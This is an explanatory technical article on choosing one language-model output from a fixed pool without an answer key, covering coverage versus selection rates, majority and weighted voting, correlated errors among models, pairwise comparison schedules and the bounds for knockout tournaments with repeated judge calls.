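# Tournaments, capped pairwise comparison and majority votes for choosing among model outputs without a verifier

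## Choosing from a fixed pool without an answer key

Test-time selection means picking one output from several that a language model produced for the same request. The model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, so two runs usually differ, and a model that fails at a task nineteen times may succeed on the twentieth. More runs make it more likely that at least one output is right, but the user wants only one answer.

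The N outputs for one task form the candidate pool. The pool's coverage, which researchers measure as pass@N, is the chance that it contains at least one correct output. If each output is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.05, coverage is 56% for a pool of 16 and 99% for a pool of 100.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool, rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.44% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answer without the key, using majority vote and reward models (models trained to score answers). Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems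 answered correctly. Much newer models also show a gap on harder questions between how often the pool contains a correct answer and how often one is chosen.

### Verifiers and judges

A verifier is a check that determines whether an answer is correct. Examples include an answer key, a full test suite for a program, and the proof checker in the programming language Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Selection is trivial with a verifier, since it only requires checking every candidate and keeping one that passes. When Brown and colleagues gave a coding model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs, with the projects' own tests as the check, the share of bugs fixed rose from 15.9% to 56%.

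A judge gives a fallible opinion on which output is better, or on whether one is right. The judge can be a human marker or a language model, such as one that reads two essays and names the stronger. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares a language model judge with hard-coded checks on 120 tasks in which AI agents operated desktop software. The hard-coded checks, which read the final state of the application, agreed with human annotators on 113 tasks. The judge, which inspected the record of the agent's actions, agreed with them on 95.

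Even the hard-coded check disagreed with people seven times, and real test suites miss some errors. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that incorrect programs commonly passed in two standard coding benchmarks because the tests covered too few cases. The literature also uses the word "verifier" loosely. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a language model that rates attempts on a 20-point scale, though such a model is a judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses it for unit tests, majority votes and language-model judges.

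Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, list the few places where a verifier exists (code with tests, formal proofs, numeric answers with a key) and argue that most deployments have none. The reason varies by task. When the task is to prove X, every candidate ends with X, so comparing final answers with a key can't distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones. Lean could check the argument only after someone translated it from mathematical English into formal code. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes natural-language proofs as unverifiable and often subjective, and says that human labels are hard to avoid.

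Standards for essays are hard to write down as a test. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) suggests the term "semi-verifiable" for open-ended questions in fields like poetry and philosophy, where practitioners can tell good work from bad but struggle to turn that judgment into a procedure. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found no detectable agreement between LLM judges' ranking of short physics essays and the human ranking. A research plan can be tested by carrying it out, but it is impractical to run sixteen research projects to choose among sixteen plans. Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes scientific hypotheses, therefore ranks its proposals by comparing them head to head, as *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes.

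### Coverage times selection

Iyengar writes the chance of ending up with a correct answer as a product:

P(success) = P(the pool contains a correct candidate) × P(the procedure picks a correct one, given that the pool contains one).

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and the pool holds a correct candidate on 80 of them. If the procedure picks a correct candidate on 60 of those 80, the selection rate is 75% and success is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. The other 20 of the 80 are selection failures, where the procedure chose an incorrect answer although the pool contained a correct one. Now suppose a larger pool raises coverage to 90%, but the extra candidates include some persuasive wrong ones and the selection rate drops to two in three. Success is still 60%, so the extra computation did not improve the result. The MATH figures follow roughly this pattern. Dividing success by coverage gives a selection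 rate of 49% at 100 answers and 42% at 10,000.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats coverage and the ability to recognise a good candidate as separate resources. Sampling supplies coverage, but recognising a good candidate requires information about the candidates beyond the fact that they were sampled.

Separating coverage from selection shows where a system fails. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran brackets over 16 candidates per problem and counted both kinds of failure. On 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with candidates written by Gemini-3.1-Pro, the reported percentages imply 156 correct answers, 103 pools with no correct candidate and 41 selection failures. Coverage was 66%, and selection succeeded in 79% of the pools that had a correct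 candidate, so a perfect judge would have added almost 14 points. On 93 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, with GPT-5.2, there were 39 correct answers, 53 pools with no correct candidate and one selection failure. A perfect judge would have added only one point there, so only a better generator or more samples could have helped much.

A high selection rate doesn't prove that the judge is good. If 12 of the 16 candidates in a pool are correct, a random pick is right 75% of the time. The fair baseline is the success rate of a single random output, pass@1, divided by coverage. Guan and Du also had GPT-5.2 complete the last move of a chess game so that it was legal, with eight candidates per problem. Pass@1 was 57.33% and coverage was 80%, so a random pick from a pool with a correct candidate would have been right 72% of the time. Their bracket was right on 70% of all problems,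 a selection rate of 87.5%.

The coverage formula 1 − (1 − p)^N holds for one task, and using an average p overstates coverage for a set of tasks of unequal difficulty. If one task has p = 0.4 and another has p = 0, the average is 0.2, and the formula gives 97% coverage at N = 16. True coverage is 50%, because the second task is never solved. Bay and Yearick prove the general statement. The chance of missing N times, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality its average over unequal tasks is at least its value at the average p. Iyengar puts the average solve rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH problems at 27%. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

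Coverage is an upper limit on a selection method's success rate only if both are measured on the same pool of attempts. Kwok and colleagues report 98.9% coverage on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 86.5% success for their selection method. The coverage figure is for attempts pooled from the benchmark's whole leaderboard, not the pool the method chose from, so the 12-point difference doesn't show how often the method missed a correct attempt.

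### Three families of procedure

Majority vote, the simplest procedure, groups the candidates by final answer and returns the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes. It needs no judge, but it works only when answers can be grouped and counted.

Brackets and capped comparisons both use matches, in which one or more judge calls decide between two candidates. The judge's most important quality is its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it prefers a correct candidate to an incorrect one. A bracket eliminates losing candidates until one is left. Single elimination, or knockout, removes a candidate after one loss, and double elimination removes it after two.

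Capped comparison covers any schedule that sets a maximum number of comparisons in advance. This includes brackets, but the term is most useful for schedules that keep every candidate in play and add up results at the end. A Swiss schedule runs a fixed number of rounds, pairing candidates with similar records. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a league, which compares each candidate with K randomly drawn opponents and selects the one with the highest average win rate. Kwok and colleagues use a pivot schedule, which first compares each candidate with its two neighbours on a random ring, then compares every candidate with the k best performers, called pivots. These schedules approximate a round robin, which compares every candidate with every other.

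All of these procedures are finite because the operator fixes the pool size and the number of judge calls, or a ceiling on it, beforehand. They always end with a choice, but that choice may be wrong. On the 53 tournament problems where GPT-5.2 produced nothing correct, the bracket still declared a winner each time. A procedure that accepts or rejects candidates one by one can instead abstain, as one selector in Iyengar's analysis does when the check accepts none of them.

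The pool is also fixed, so a selection procedure cannot write a new answer. *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes a system that can, by reading several of its own answers and composing a final one. On questions about internal company notes, the answer it composed from five originals beat all of them 23.7% of the time. Coverage is an upper limit for every procedure that must return a member of the pool, but not for a system that composes its own answer.

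### What the schedules cost

Each match in an elimination tournament produces exactly one loss, so the number of matches equals the total number of losses. With N candidates, single elimination removes N − 1 candidates after one loss each, so it takes N − 1 matches. Double elimination removes N − 1 candidates after two losses each, and the winner may also have lost once, so it takes 2(N − 1) or 2N − 1 matches.

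There are more judge calls than matches, partly because of position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a candidate for its place in the prompt. A biased judge might pick essay X when X comes first and essay Y when Y comes first. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. Guan and Du keep a preference only if both orders give the same result, and otherwise choose at random. They also put each match to five judges with differently worded prompts, so one match takes ten calls. The table leaves out the 16 calls that generate the candidates.

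| Schedule | Matches for N candidates | Matches, N = 16 | Judge calls, both orders | Judge calls, both orders and five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single elimination | N − 1 | 15 | 30 | 150 |
| Double elimination | 2(N − 1) to 2N − 1 | 30–31 | 60–62 | 300–310 |
| Swiss, log₂ N rounds (rounded up) | (N/2) × rounds | 32 | 64 | 320 |
| League, K = 3 opponents each | N × K | 48 | 96 | 480 |
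| Pivot schedule, k = 3 pivots | N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 | 58 | 116 | 580 |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 240 | 1,200 |

The gap in the number of matches between a Swiss schedule and a round robin widens with N. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used a Swiss schedule to rank debating models, states that the number of matches grows as N log N for a Swiss schedule and as N² for a round robin. At N = 64, a Swiss schedule takes 192 matches and a round robin takes 2,016.

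With 16 candidates, four rounds and no draws, a Swiss schedule chooses its winner just as a knockout does. Unbeaten candidates play only each other, so eight are left after the first round, then four, two and one. Those 15 matches decide the winner, and the other 17 affect only the lower places. A Swiss schedule needs more than log₂ N rounds for a candidate to lose early and still win.

The number of calls is also only a rough measure of computation, because a comparison prompt contains two candidates and a rating prompt contains one. With five judges, rating 16 candidates separately requires reading 80 candidates, while the knockout's 150 calls require reading 300. Guan and Du put the difference in input text at up to about four times. The schedules also rank differently by waiting time. A knockout over 16 candidates needs four consecutive rounds, but all 120 matches of a round robin can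 run at once, so the schedule with the most calls may finish first.

Like swapping the order, the ring pass of Kwok and colleagues counters position bias, but without doubling the calls. Every candidate appears once in the first slot and once in the second, so the bias cancels on average, though not within any one pair. Repeating a call multiplies the compute used, whether or not it improves the result. It doesn't help against persistent errors, which are mistakes on a given pair that recur when the same question is asked again.

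### Cycles, win counts and ratings

A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. If C beats A instead, the three form a cycle, and the draw decides who wins a three-candidate bracket, because whichever candidate skips the first round wins. Guan and Du found that their judges' preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of the triples they examined. But a judge tossing a coin would score 75%, since only two of the eight possible results for three matches are cycles.

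The Copeland winner is the candidate that wins the most matches in a full round robin. A candidate that beats 14 of its 15 opponents will normally be the Copeland winner, but a knockout eliminates it if it meets the fifteenth in the first round. On the chess-legality problems, Guan and Du ran all 28 matches among the eight candidates. The Copeland winner was correct on 75.67% of problems, against 70% for the seven-match knockout and a coverage of 80%. The full round robin therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the knockout and coverage, using four times as many matches.

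The Bradley–Terry model turns match results into ratings. It gives each candidate i a strength r_i and sets the chance that i beats j at 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))). Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Because each candidate has a single strength, the model can't represent a judge that reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the model, such a cycle can arise only by chance.

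Kwok and colleagues use the formula in the opposite direction. Their judge scores both candidates, they rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and the formula converts the difference into a fraction of a win. Because the difference can't exceed 1, the higher-scoring candidate gets at most 0.73 of a win. These fractions are meant for ranking candidates, not for estimating the chance that the judge is right.

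## Majority voting over a fixed pool of answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, the form of majority vote that became standard for language models. The prompt contains a few worked examples so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The method samples many responses to one question and extracts the final answer from each, for instance the first number after "The answer is". It then returns the most frequent answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

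The experiments drew 40 samples per question and compared the majority vote with greedy decoding, which produces a single chain of reasoning by taking the most probable next token at every step. Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The vote counts all the chains that end in the same answer, so an answer that the model reaches through many individually unlikely chains can beat the one that greedy decoding produces.

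Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning chains agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Voting gained little or nothing where the model had no such tendency. When UL2-20B, the smallest model tested, had to say whether a coin was still heads up after some flips, voting raised its accuracy only from 50.4% to 50.5%. When it had to join the last letters of words, its accuracy stayed at zero.

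### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual justification for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers when each voter is right with a probability p above one half and the voters err independently. Under those conditions, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) summarises it, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

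With five voters at p = 0.6, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

Twenty-five such voters reach about 85%, and 101 reach about 98%. When p is below 0.5, majority voting lowers accuracy. The majority vote of five voters at p = 0.4 is right only 31.7% of the time, and this figure falls towards zero as voters are added.

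### Convergence to the most likely answer

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that when there are more than two possible answers, one with only 20% of the samples can win if the other 80% all differ from one another. Having only two possible answers is the worst case, because every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. In a large pool, the correct answer wins when it is more likely than any other single answer, even if its probability is low.

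The proof is short. Take the model's most likely answer and one rival, and score each sample +1 if it gives the top answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The expected score per sample is the gap γ between their probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its expected value, puts the chance that the rival draws level or ahead after N samples at no more than exp(−Nγ²/2). Adding this up over all the rivals, with γ now the gap to the closest of them, gives the bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026):

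P(the vote returns the most likely answer) ≥ 1 − (A − 1) × exp(−Nγ²/2),

where A is the number of possible answers. The number of samples needed therefore grows as 1/γ², so halving the gap quadruples the cost. The table gives the number that makes the vote return the more likely of two answers 95% of the time. The last column uses a normal approximation, and it shows that the bound asks for a little over twice as many samples as necessary.

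| Probabilities of the two answers | Gap | Samples by the bound | Samples actually needed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 150 | 65 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 600 | 270 |
| 51% and 49% | 2 points | 15,000 | 6,800 |

The proof does not require the most likely answer to be correct. Chen, Pan and colleagues, who proposed the league schedule, give the example of a model that produces the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. As N grows, the chance that the vote picks the correct answer tends to zero, even though a single sample is correct almost half the time. The vote can fail in the same way when developers use it as a training signal.

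When each sample has a 45% chance of being correct and a 46% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the accuracy of majority voting declines very slowly as samples are added. By the normal approximation, with ties broken at random, the vote is right about 46% of the time at 100 samples, 37% at 1,000 and 15% at 10,000. Voting is slightly more accurate than a single sample at first, because it filters out the 9% of samples that give some third answer. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives an upper bound on the success rate with N samples, which for these numbers is exp(−N(√0.46 − √0.45)²) and falls below 1% only at about 84,000 samples. For pools of ordinary size, the vote is therefore close to a coin toss between the two leading answers, but a wider gap between them lowers accuracy with far fewer samples.

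### Accuracy that rises and then falls

As samples are added, the vote's accuracy over a whole benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling and estimate that the vote usually settles within a few dozen samples. The ceiling explains why accuracy levelled off near 41% in Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment while coverage kept climbing.

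Accuracy can exceed that limit before falling towards it as samples are added. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analyses a benchmark of two-answer questions that mixes easy ones, which the model gets right more than half the time, with hard ones, which it gets right less than half the time. If 60% of the questions are easy, with an 85% chance of a correct sample, and 40% are hard, with a 40% chance, a single sample is right 67% of the time. The majority vote is right 71.1% of the time with five samples, 69.7% with eleven and about 61% with 101, and its accuracy approaches 60% as more are added.

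Accuracy rises before it falls because the gap between the two answers' probabilities is wider on the easy questions. The gap there is 70 points, so a few samples capture nearly all the gains. On the hard questions it is only 20 points, so losses keep accumulating long after the gains have stopped. If the gap is instead wider on the hard questions, as when the chance of a correct answer is 65% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, accuracy can fall first and recover later.

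Chen, Davis and colleagues found the rise and fall in real data too. They had GPT-3.5 classify 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with four possible verdicts, using between 2 and 1,000 calls per claim. On one easy claim, a call gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56%. At those rates, a vote over 25 samples would be right about 12% of the time, and a vote over 100 less than 1%. GPT-3.5 is out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any model given a mix of easy and hard questions. On Guan and Du's chess problems, for example, voting did worse than a single sample.

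For the two-level benchmark, there is a formula for the best number of calls:

N* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))],

where α is the share of easy questions and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a correct sample on easy and hard ones. It gives 5.2 for the example above, which matches the peak at five. Chen, Davis and colleagues report that the formula predicted the best number exactly in all their synthetic tests. On real tasks, someone has to estimate the mix of difficulties from questions with known answers, so an operator with no answer key at all can't use it.

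More varied samples don't reliably help either. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that varied prompts raise coverage whenever they make the correct answer more likely to appear. With many samples, the vote improves only if the varied prompts make the correct answer the most common one, and it gets worse if they spread the samples so that the correct answer is no longer the most common.

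### Samples from one model as voters

Samples from one model can violate Condorcet's conditions even when the model's average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose one model is right on 60% of its samples for every two-answer question, and another is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both average 60%. A five-sample majority vote raises the first model's accuracy to 68.3% but leaves the second's at 60%, because its five samples on any question all give the same answer.

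Real models fall in between. Bay and Yearick measured the dependence between samples on the same question and found it close to zero, as expected when each sample is a fresh draw. But all the samples come from the same distribution, so they share the same solve rate and the same most common wrong answer. If a misconception makes the wrong answer more likely, it does so for every sample, and the better-than-even condition fails for all of them on that question. Across a benchmark, this looks like correlated voting.

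A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss. If the average correlation between voters is ρ, then n voters carry as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and this can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, 100 samples are worth about nine, and no number of samples is worth more than ten. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to estimating a model's average accuracy and keep it apart from the question of which answer wins, since a low effective number doesn't by itself make the vote wrong.

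*Odds Law* (2026) proves that shared causes of error leave a majority vote with a permanent error rate only if they sometimes make voters more likely to be wrong than right. Otherwise they just slow convergence. Suppose voters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of all two-answer questions. If a common difficulty lowers their accuracy to 55% on the remaining fifth, a large enough vote still gets every question right, but if it lowers their accuracy to 30%, the vote can never get more than 80% of the questions right.

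### Voters from different models

An obvious remedy is to collect votes from several models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much that would help. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

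When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face data, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

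Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since a well-written wrong option can attract all the models. Whatever its cause, the agreement harms a majority vote, because wrong votes are more likely to win when they concentrate on one option than when they are scattered. The finding about accuracy also suggests that the best available models are less independent of one another than their different brand names imply, which limits the benefit of combining them in a panel.

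*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found the same problem among models acting as judges. Nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.39 in the formula above. Their majority verdict was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been with independent votes.

Majority voting can improve accuracy even when the voters share a model and their errors are only partly independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that label speakers at city council meetings. All three use the same model but give it different examples or a different stretch of the meeting. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was 87.7% accurate, higher than any of the three alone.

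### Weighted votes

A plain vote counts a careful answer and a careless one equally. A weighted vote gives each candidate a weight, adds up the weights for each answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Good weights can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* considers an idealised case with two possible answers, where each sample has a 60% chance of being correct and correct samples carry twice the weight of incorrect ones. Two correct samples out of five are then enough to win, which raises the five-sample success rate from 68% to 91%.

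Weights that track correctness are hard to find. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each answer by the probability that the model assigned to its chain of reasoning, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote. The model had given its correct and incorrect chains nearly the same probability, so the weights were nearly equal and added almost no information.

Weighted voting can also select a wrong answer when the weights are informative. In a large pool, it converges on the answer with the highest product of frequency and average weight. If the correct answer has a 20% share and an average weight of 1, and a wrong answer has a 50% share and an average weight of 0.5, the wrong answer wins by 0.25 to 0.20. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves more generally that, with enough samples, weighted voting can keep a constant shortfall even when the model that supplies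 the weights is accurate.

### Voting against picking the best-scored run

If each candidate has a score, the obvious alternative to a weighted vote is to return the highest-scoring candidate. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So et al., 2026) compares the two methods on search agents, which are language models that search a document collection over many steps before answering. The questions come from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, and each asks for something that fits a list of clues. The agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, ran independently up to eight times on each question.

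They tested two scores. One, called DeepConf, measures the model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it generated. The other measures retrieval grounding as the largest share of the words in the run's final written answer that occurs in any single document the run retrieved. The oracle in the last row always picks a correct run if there is one, so its score is the pool's coverage.

| Method (accuracy in %) | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
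|---|---|---|---|
| Average single run | 58.9 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Simple majority | 58.9 | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| Vote weighted by token confidence | 60.3 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Vote weighted by grounding | 63.3 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| Single run with the highest confidence | 60.2 | 61.5 | 60.7 |
| Single run with the best grounding | 63.3 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| Oracle | 70.1 | 79.7 | 86.7 |

Token confidence was a poor guide because of what Kook and colleagues call copy inflation. A model assigns high probability to words it copies from a document in its context, whether or not the document is relevant. The median run copied 93% of its content from retrieved documents, so right and wrong runs had about the same confidence. Grounding avoids this problem because it compares the answer with the documents directly.

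On the full benchmark of 830 questions, at least one run was correct on 616, and the grounding-weighted vote missed 26 of those. In 24 of the 26, a wrong run had found documents on the right topic, reached the wrong conclusion, and received a high grounding score for repeating their contents.

Picking the single highest-scoring run is vulnerable to that error because one badly mistaken score can decide the answer. In a vote, correct runs that agree can together outweigh the mistaken one. In one failure, on a question about a cricket match, a wrong run scored 0.235 and the correct run 0.141. A second correct run with the same score would have raised the correct answer's total to 0.282, enough to win the vote, but the single-run method would still have picked the wrong answer. The table fits this explanation. With two runs, the grounding vote and the single pick do equally well, because when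 the runs disagree each answer has only one score and both methods choose the higher. The vote leads by 2.2 points with four runs and 4.7 with eight.

Picking by token confidence did slightly worse with eight runs than with four, because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong run with high confidence.

The percentages for eight runs are consistent with a sample of 150 questions, in which case the 4.7-point lead would be seven questions. The evidence that grounding weights beat a plain count is stronger. On all 830 questions, the grounding-weighted vote scored 71.1% and simple majority 62.0%, with a coverage of 74.2%. The weights made a large difference on the 122 questions where only one or two of the eight runs were right. The grounding-weighted vote chose the correct answer on 84.4% of these, and the confidence-weighted vote on 49.2%.

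Kook and colleagues also produced correlated errors by giving another model, gpt-oss-120b, a document collection that didn't cover the questions. Average single-run accuracy fell from 78.7% to 59.6%. Simple majority voting scored 58.7%, which is too close to 59.6% to show that voting did harm. Voting had added 3.3 points with suitable documents, but it added nothing here, even though coverage was 72.0%.

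### Answers that cannot be counted

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-consistency applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set. Multiple-choice letters and numbers meet that condition, and names nearly do. On one question, Kook and colleagues' eight runs named Toke Makinwa three times (counting "Tóke Makinwa." and "Toke Makinwa" as one answer), Lilly Singh three times and two other people once each. Grounding weights broke the tie in favour of Makinwa, the correct answer.

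Majority voting is harder when the answers are lists. One of the search tasks in *KARL* asks for every entity that meets a condition, and the average answer has about 15 entries. If each run has an independent 90% chance of including each of 15 correct entries, and adds no wrong ones, two runs produce identical lists only about 5% of the time. Wrong entries would make matches even rarer, so almost every list would get only one vote. Another task asks for a medical report of several paragraphs, and no two runs will write the same one.

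Clustering groups answers that differ in form but agree in content, so that their votes can be counted together. The simplest version ignores capitals, spacing and punctuation, as Kook and colleagues' rule does. If the grouping is too strict, it splits the vote. For example, when half the samples give the correct answer but are divided equally between two phrasings, each phrasing gets 25% and loses to a wrong answer with 30%. Grouping too loosely merges different answers, such as two dates a year apart. Wang and colleagues suggested that voting could extend to open-ended text given a good test of whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

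A language model can supply that test. Universal Self-Consistency, a method from 2023, puts all the candidates in one prompt and has a model choose the response most consistent with the others. This removes the need for matching strings but again relies on a fallible judge, which may miss a contradiction or mistake similar wording for agreement. Kook and colleagues estimate that methods of this type use at least as much computation as one additional run.

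## Single elimination with repeated comparisons

A majority vote over a large pool fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. A knockout compares candidates instead of counting them, so a correct candidate can win even if no other candidate in the pool is correct. Chen, Pan and colleagues proved two theorems about when a correct candidate wins reliably and how fast the failure rate falls as computation grows. Their algorithm needs only a language model, which both writes the candidates and judges them.

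### The algorithm

The model writes N solutions to a problem independently. The algorithm then pairs them at random and asks the judge to compare each pair K times. The solution that wins more of the K comparisons advances, and if the number of solutions is odd, one of them skips the round. One solution is left after ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. This takes N calls to write the solutions and K(N − 1) calls to compare them.

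The judge model is prompted to compare the two solutions step by step, check both for mistakes, and then name the better one or declare a tie. Half of the K calls show the solutions in one order and half in the other, to counter position bias.

Both theorems concern one problem at a time and rest on two assumptions:

- The model writes a correct solution with probability p_gen, which is greater than 0.
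- Whenever a correct solution meets an incorrect one, each judge call prefers the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which is greater than 0.5. The calls err independently of one another.

It doesn't matter how the judge decides between two correct solutions or two incorrect ones. A knockout can also succeed when correct answers are rare, even with a p_gen of 1%, as long as the second assumption holds.

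### Following one correct candidate up the bracket

The algorithm can fail in two ways. The pool may contain no correct solution, which happens with probability (1 − p_gen)^N. Otherwise, the bracket may eliminate every correct solution.

The bound on the second risk starts with a single match between a correct and an incorrect solution. The correct one should win at least a share p_comp of the K calls on average, and it can lose only if its actual share is one half or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the bound for majority voting, the probability of this is at most exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²).

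Now pick any correct solution in the pool and trace its path from the first round to the final. Its first opponent is either correct or incorrect. If the opponent is correct, a correct solution advances whatever the judge decides. If the opponent is incorrect, a correct solution advances unless the judge's majority is wrong. Either way, the next match on the path again starts with a correct solution, though perhaps not the original one, and the same argument applies. The path has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, so the chance of an error somewhere along it is at most the sum of the chances for each match. Adding the two risks gives the first theorem:

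P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²).

In a bracket of 64, only six of the 63 matches lie on the correct solution's path. Errors in the other matches can change which opponents it meets, but the second assumption covers every possible opponent, so the bound holds for every draw.

Suppose p_gen is 0.2, p_comp is 0.7 and the failure rate must stay below 0.1. Allowing half of that for each term gives

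N ≥ (1/p_gen) × ln(2/0.1) = 15.0, rounded up to a full bracket of 16,

K ≥ ln(2 × 4/0.1) / (2 × 0.2²) = 54.8, rounded up to 55.

The total is 16 + 55 × 15 = 841 calls. This number depends mostly on the judge's accuracy, because K grows with the inverse square of p_comp − 0.5. If p_comp were 0.6 instead of 0.7, each match would need 220 calls instead of 55.

Lowering the failure rate takes comparatively few extra calls, since N and K grow only logarithmically as it falls. Chen and colleagues use this for tasks in which the model must solve every one of several sub-problems. With ten sub-problems and p_gen = 0.2 for each, a single attempt at the whole task succeeds about once in ten million tries. To keep the overall failure rate below 0.1, each sub-problem needs a failure rate below 0.01. A knockout with N = 32 and K = 87 achieves that with 2,729 calls per sub-problem, or 27,290 for all ten.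 The calculation assumes that the judge can compare solutions to each sub-problem separately.

### Larger pools with a fixed number of calls

The first bound gets worse if N grows while K stays fixed, because the path gets longer. But the proof follows only one correct solution, and a larger pool usually contains several. The second theorem accounts for all of them.

Let p_i be the probability that a solution still in the bracket after i rounds is correct, so that p_0 = p_gen. Let q be the probability that the majority of K calls picks the correct solution over an incorrect one, which Chen and colleagues write as p_comp,K. The two solutions in a match come from separate parts of the bracket, so they are independent. The winner is correct if both are correct, or if exactly one is correct and the judge picks it:

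p_{i+1} ≥ p_i² + 2p_i(1 − p_i)q = p_i + (2q − 1)(p_i − p_i²).

The last term is positive whenever q is above 0.5 and p_i is between 0 and 1, so each round raises the chance of a correct winner. If q is the same for every correct–incorrect pair, the two sides are equal, so the recursion gives the exact success rate.

With K = 1 in the worked example, q is 0.7. Over the four rounds of a 16-candidate bracket, the chance of a correct solution rises from 0.20 to 0.26, 0.34, 0.43 and finally 0.53. The whole process uses 31 calls. The table gives the recursion's results for other choices of N and K.

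| Candidates N | Calls per match K | Total calls | Chance of a correct winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 31 | 53% |
| 16 | 3 | 61 | 69% |
| 16 | 5 | 91 | 78% |
| 16 | 55 | 841 | 97% |
| 64 | 1 | 127 | 72% |
| 64 | 5 | 379 | 96% |
| 512 | 1 | 1,023 | 91% |

The 841 calls that the first theorem requires for a 90% success rate would achieve 97%, almost the same as the pool's coverage. A bracket of 64 with five calls per match does nearly as well with less than half as many calls. Using the calls only to enlarge the pool is less efficient, since 512 candidates with one call per match reach only 91%.

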